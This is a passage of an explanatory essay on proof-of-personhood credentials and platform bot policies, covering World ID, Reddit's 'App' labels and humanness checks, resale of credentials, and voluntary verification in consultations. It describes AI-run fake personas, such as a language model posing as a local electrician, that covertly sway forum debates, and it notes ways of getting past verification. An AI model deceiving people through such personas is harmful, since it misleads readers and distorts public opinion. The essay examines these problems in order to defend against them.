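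New partners could speed up adoption of World's "proof of human" system. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder among them. World's app is now available in more than 150 countries, but people still have to visit an Orb for the strongest proof (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). Biometric Update reported that the Philippine privacy authority ordered the company in October 2025 to stop processing data there, and that the company said it would appeal. TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) connects the layoffs that began in June 2026 with the company's difficulty in convincing regulators and making money.

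Vouching requires no documents or scanners. Duniter, software for cryptocurrencies that pay every member a basic income, has members certify one another under rules about the number and timing of certifications. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) examines how well this keeps out people with several accounts. Other projects hand out tokens at physical gatherings, and nobody can collect two if all the gatherings take place at the same time.

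*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by the computer scientist John Douceur that, without a central authority, a network can prevent one actor from posing as many only under unrealistic assumptions. Some programs instead look for fakes by spreading trust outwards from members known to be honest. They assume that fake accounts have few links to real people, which was a better assumption when fake accounts were worse at conversation. A bot that chats pleasantly for months could probably make a fair number of friends, some of whom might vouch for it.

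Phone and payment checks are the most common and the weakest. Anyone can rent virtual phone numbers, and DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes shops that sell ready-made accounts, including Gmail accounts from about $1.37. A monthly fee raises the cost of running thousands of bots, but it hardly matters to an operator who needs only one convincing fake persona, such as an electrician.

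### What platforms had introduced by late 2026

After the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would need to know whether its users were human, but never their names (quoted in Social Media Today). In March 2026, Reddit gave details of an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways and a check for accounts that behave suspiciously (PPC Land, 2026). The labels have appeared on profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

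Huffman said that anyone who sees the label knows they are interacting with a machine. But developers get the label by registering their software, which the operator of a covert bot won't do, so an account without the label may still be a bot.

Reddit's check applies only in rare cases. The company considered three methods and prefers those that reveal least about the user. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit began with on-device checks such as passkeys, which users typically unlock with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. These checks suggest that a person was briefly present, but not that each account belongs to a different person. The Zurich team could presumably have passed them for all 13 of its surviving accounts in a few minutes. World ID would limit each person to one account, and Huffman spoke warmly of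 this type of service. Reddit treated government documents as a last resort, for countries whose laws require them.

Reddit chose not to restrict AI-written text, although individual forums can set stricter rules. Its policy is to confirm that a person runs the account behind a post, whether or not that person used a chatbot to write it.

It is hard to say whether any of this has reduced covert persuasion. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day on average, but it was already doing so before the new policy. According to Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026), Reddit's updated AI systems prevent about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. These figures count what the company caught, and most of it was probably advertising. Reddit doesn't seem to have published how many accounts it asked for proof or how many failed. In November, Novaknown's *Reddit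 Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) pointed out that the company still checked only accounts it suspected, while sellers offered upvotes at two cents each.

X also labels helpful bots. In November 2025 it began to show its estimate of the country or region where each account is based. This can expose an account that poses as an American patriot but posts from another continent. However, software that reroutes internet traffic can make the location wrong, and even a correct location doesn't show whether a person is writing. Digg, which was trying to compete with Reddit, shut down in 2026 because it couldn't control its bots, according to poweredbyai.app's *Reddit takes on the bots with new 'human verification' requirements* (2026).

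### What one account per person prevents

In the earlier example of the wind farm thread, residents posted 12 comments in favour and 8 against, and an operator's four accounts added five each. Suppose the forum now requires a personhood credential and the operator verifies one account with their own:

| Rule | Comments for | Comments against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, four bot accounts | 12 | 28 | 70% |
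| One account per person | 12 | 13 | 52% |
| One account and one comment per person | 12 | 9 | 43% |

The limit removes most of the false majority. The second row still shows a slight false majority because a bot can post more than its share from a single account. To learn what residents think, a forum therefore has to count people instead of comments.

The limit doesn't show who wrote any of the 25 comments in the second row. The electrician's account belongs to a real person, the operator, and passes every check. But a language model writes all the electrician's posts, and he still has no turbine outside his window. If the forum displays a badge for verified people, the neighbour may trust him more than before. A personhood credential is therefore weak protection against the deception that worried Harari, a single machine in a long private argument.

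Requiring a credential makes an account's operator answerable in one respect, because a forum that discovers an AI runs the account can ban the pseudonym, and the operator can't return without someone else's credential. The forum would probably have to detect the AI from behaviour such as posting at all hours, since text detectors are unreliable on short comments.

In March 2026, World introduced AgentKit, which lets an AI agent act on behalf of a verified person, Biometric Update reports. This makes "verified" an even looser term. It makes sense for booking a restaurant, where it is enough that a person is responsible for the request, but readers of a debate would need to know whether the badge means that a person is writing or only that a person owns the software.

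### Credentials for sale

*Scarcity Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on the cost of fake identities, states that limits per person hold only to the extent that nobody can resell or share the credential they rely on and no automated agent can generate it.

In 2023 a Chinese outlet reported that dealers were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. Biometric Update noted that the report didn't establish that the scans were genuine or worked, but World, then called Worldcoin, said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* reports that the company was mainly concerned about people selling IDs they had already verified. In 2026 the online investigator ZachXBT again alleged a black market in verified accounts, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

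Adler and colleagues expect a limit of one credential per person to raise the price of buying one, because people are reluctant to sell the only one they have. That reluctance depends on how useful the credential is to them. According to The Conversation, World has paid people in its own cryptocurrency to enrol, at one time about $50 worth, and one person queuing in Kenya told the BBC "I'm jobless and I'm broke". Someone who enrolled for the money and uses none of the sites that accept the credential loses little by selling it.

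Even at $30, though, the price matters more for some kinds of deception than for others. To restore the 70% majority in the wind farm thread, the operator needs three more credentials, which cost $90. To create a false majority in the British vaping consultation, the sender would have needed about 16,500:

16,500 × $30 = $495,000

The same number of Gmail accounts at $1.37 each would cost about $23,000, and submitting a form with no checks costs almost nothing. The larger purchase would also be hard to keep secret and would probably drive up the price. So credentials protect large counts far better than small threads, where a few commenters determine what the general opinion appears to be.

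Lending is harder to prevent than selling. Websites have long used CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to stop bots, but bot operators pay people a fraction of a cent to solve each one. If each person could have only one account per site, such a business would need a new person for every account, which is a real improvement. But a willing lender could still renew an expired credential or pass a new check, then hand the credential back to the borrower. Employers or party officials could also pressure people to lend theirs, and a forum could not tell.

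### What issuers and sites could do with it

The secrecy that protects holders can also hide fraud by the issuer. If the tax office adds a thousand fake keys to the list, it can run a thousand verified accounts, and the proof will not show that they came from fake keys. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend outside audits. An auditor could compare the number of keys with the number of people who enrolled, but a government that runs influence operations is unlikely to invite an audit. An issuer could also refuse credentials to dissidents.

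Sites can undo the privacy that the credential provides by recognising a browser or tracking a device. A dishonest site could also ask for a photo of a passport under the pretext that the credential needs renewing. Someone who posts about corruption in the town council has to trust every part of this arrangement, and may stay silent for fear of exposure even if the cryptography is flawless.

Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes Huffman's promise that Reddit would confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Many users were unconvinced and said they would leave if identity checks became compulsory. They also worried about being mistaken for bots. One said she had lost an Instagram account this way, and that sending videos of herself hadn't helped. Because Reddit treats users' accusations as a sign that an account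 may be a bot, opponents could keep reporting someone with unpopular views until the site demanded proof that they were human. PPC Land also raises this danger.

Other checks have since made the promise harder to believe. In October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would move towards requiring users to log in, partly to stop companies from copying its data. McKay (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, notes that some people stay logged out for privacy. In December Reddit extended its age checks, which use the identity firm Persona. Sanders (2026), in *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*, quotes users who threatened to delete their accounts rather than show government ID, although Reddit said most people would not have to verify anything. Users who have just refused an age check are unlikely to welcome a personhood check, even though it has a different purpose.

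Making verification voluntary doesn't remove the pressure. Suppose a site has 950 people and 50 bots, and no bot gets verified. If 30% of the people verify, 665 don't, and the chance that an unverified account is a bot is:

50 / (50 + 665) ≈ 7%

If 95% of the people verify, about 48 don't, and the chance that an unverified account is an AI rises to 51%. Each person who verifies makes the rest look more suspicious, including refugees without papers and employees who are afraid of being found out. The badge becomes informative only once people who refuse it are likely to be suspected of being AIs.

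### Checks only for some actions

A site or an authority could require proof only where it counts people, and let everyone read and argue without it. Public consultations are the best candidate because they attract large numbers of fake comments and need only one proof per person. Adler and colleagues put the number of bot comments on net neutrality at nearly 18 million. Each consultation could count as a separate site, so a resident's answers about wind farms and about policing would carry different pseudonyms and nobody could combine them into a profile.

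However, a credential doesn't show that its holder has a stake in the matter. The council wants to hear from residents, and a verified person may live on another continent. A second credential could prove residence without giving an address, but it would require another issuer, and some people who have the first credential wouldn't be able to get the second.

Unequal access to verification can also distort the result. Suppose all 1,000 residents want to respond, 600 for the turbines and 400 against. If 60% of the supporters and 95% of the opponents are able and willing to verify themselves, the council receives 360 responses in favour and 380 against, so the minority prevails even though no bots took part. The gap in this example is deliberately large, but a smaller one could matter in a close case. Young people, who had an obvious interest in the vaping consultation, are among those least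 likely to have the necessary documents.

Some defenders of open consultations would add that officials should weigh the reasons people give instead of counting responses. A technician who knows that the developer has falsified its noise measurements has something to contribute even if they are too afraid to verify their identity, and one such response may deserve more attention than a thousand that only tick a box. But governments and newspapers do report the percentages, so false percentages do damage.

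The strong objections to requiring participants to prove they are people are much weaker if proof is optional. An authority could accept every response, publish separate totals for verified and unverified ones, and read the written arguments in both groups. If the totals differed sharply, officials would know to check for a large number of fake responses or for a group of residents who couldn't get a credential.
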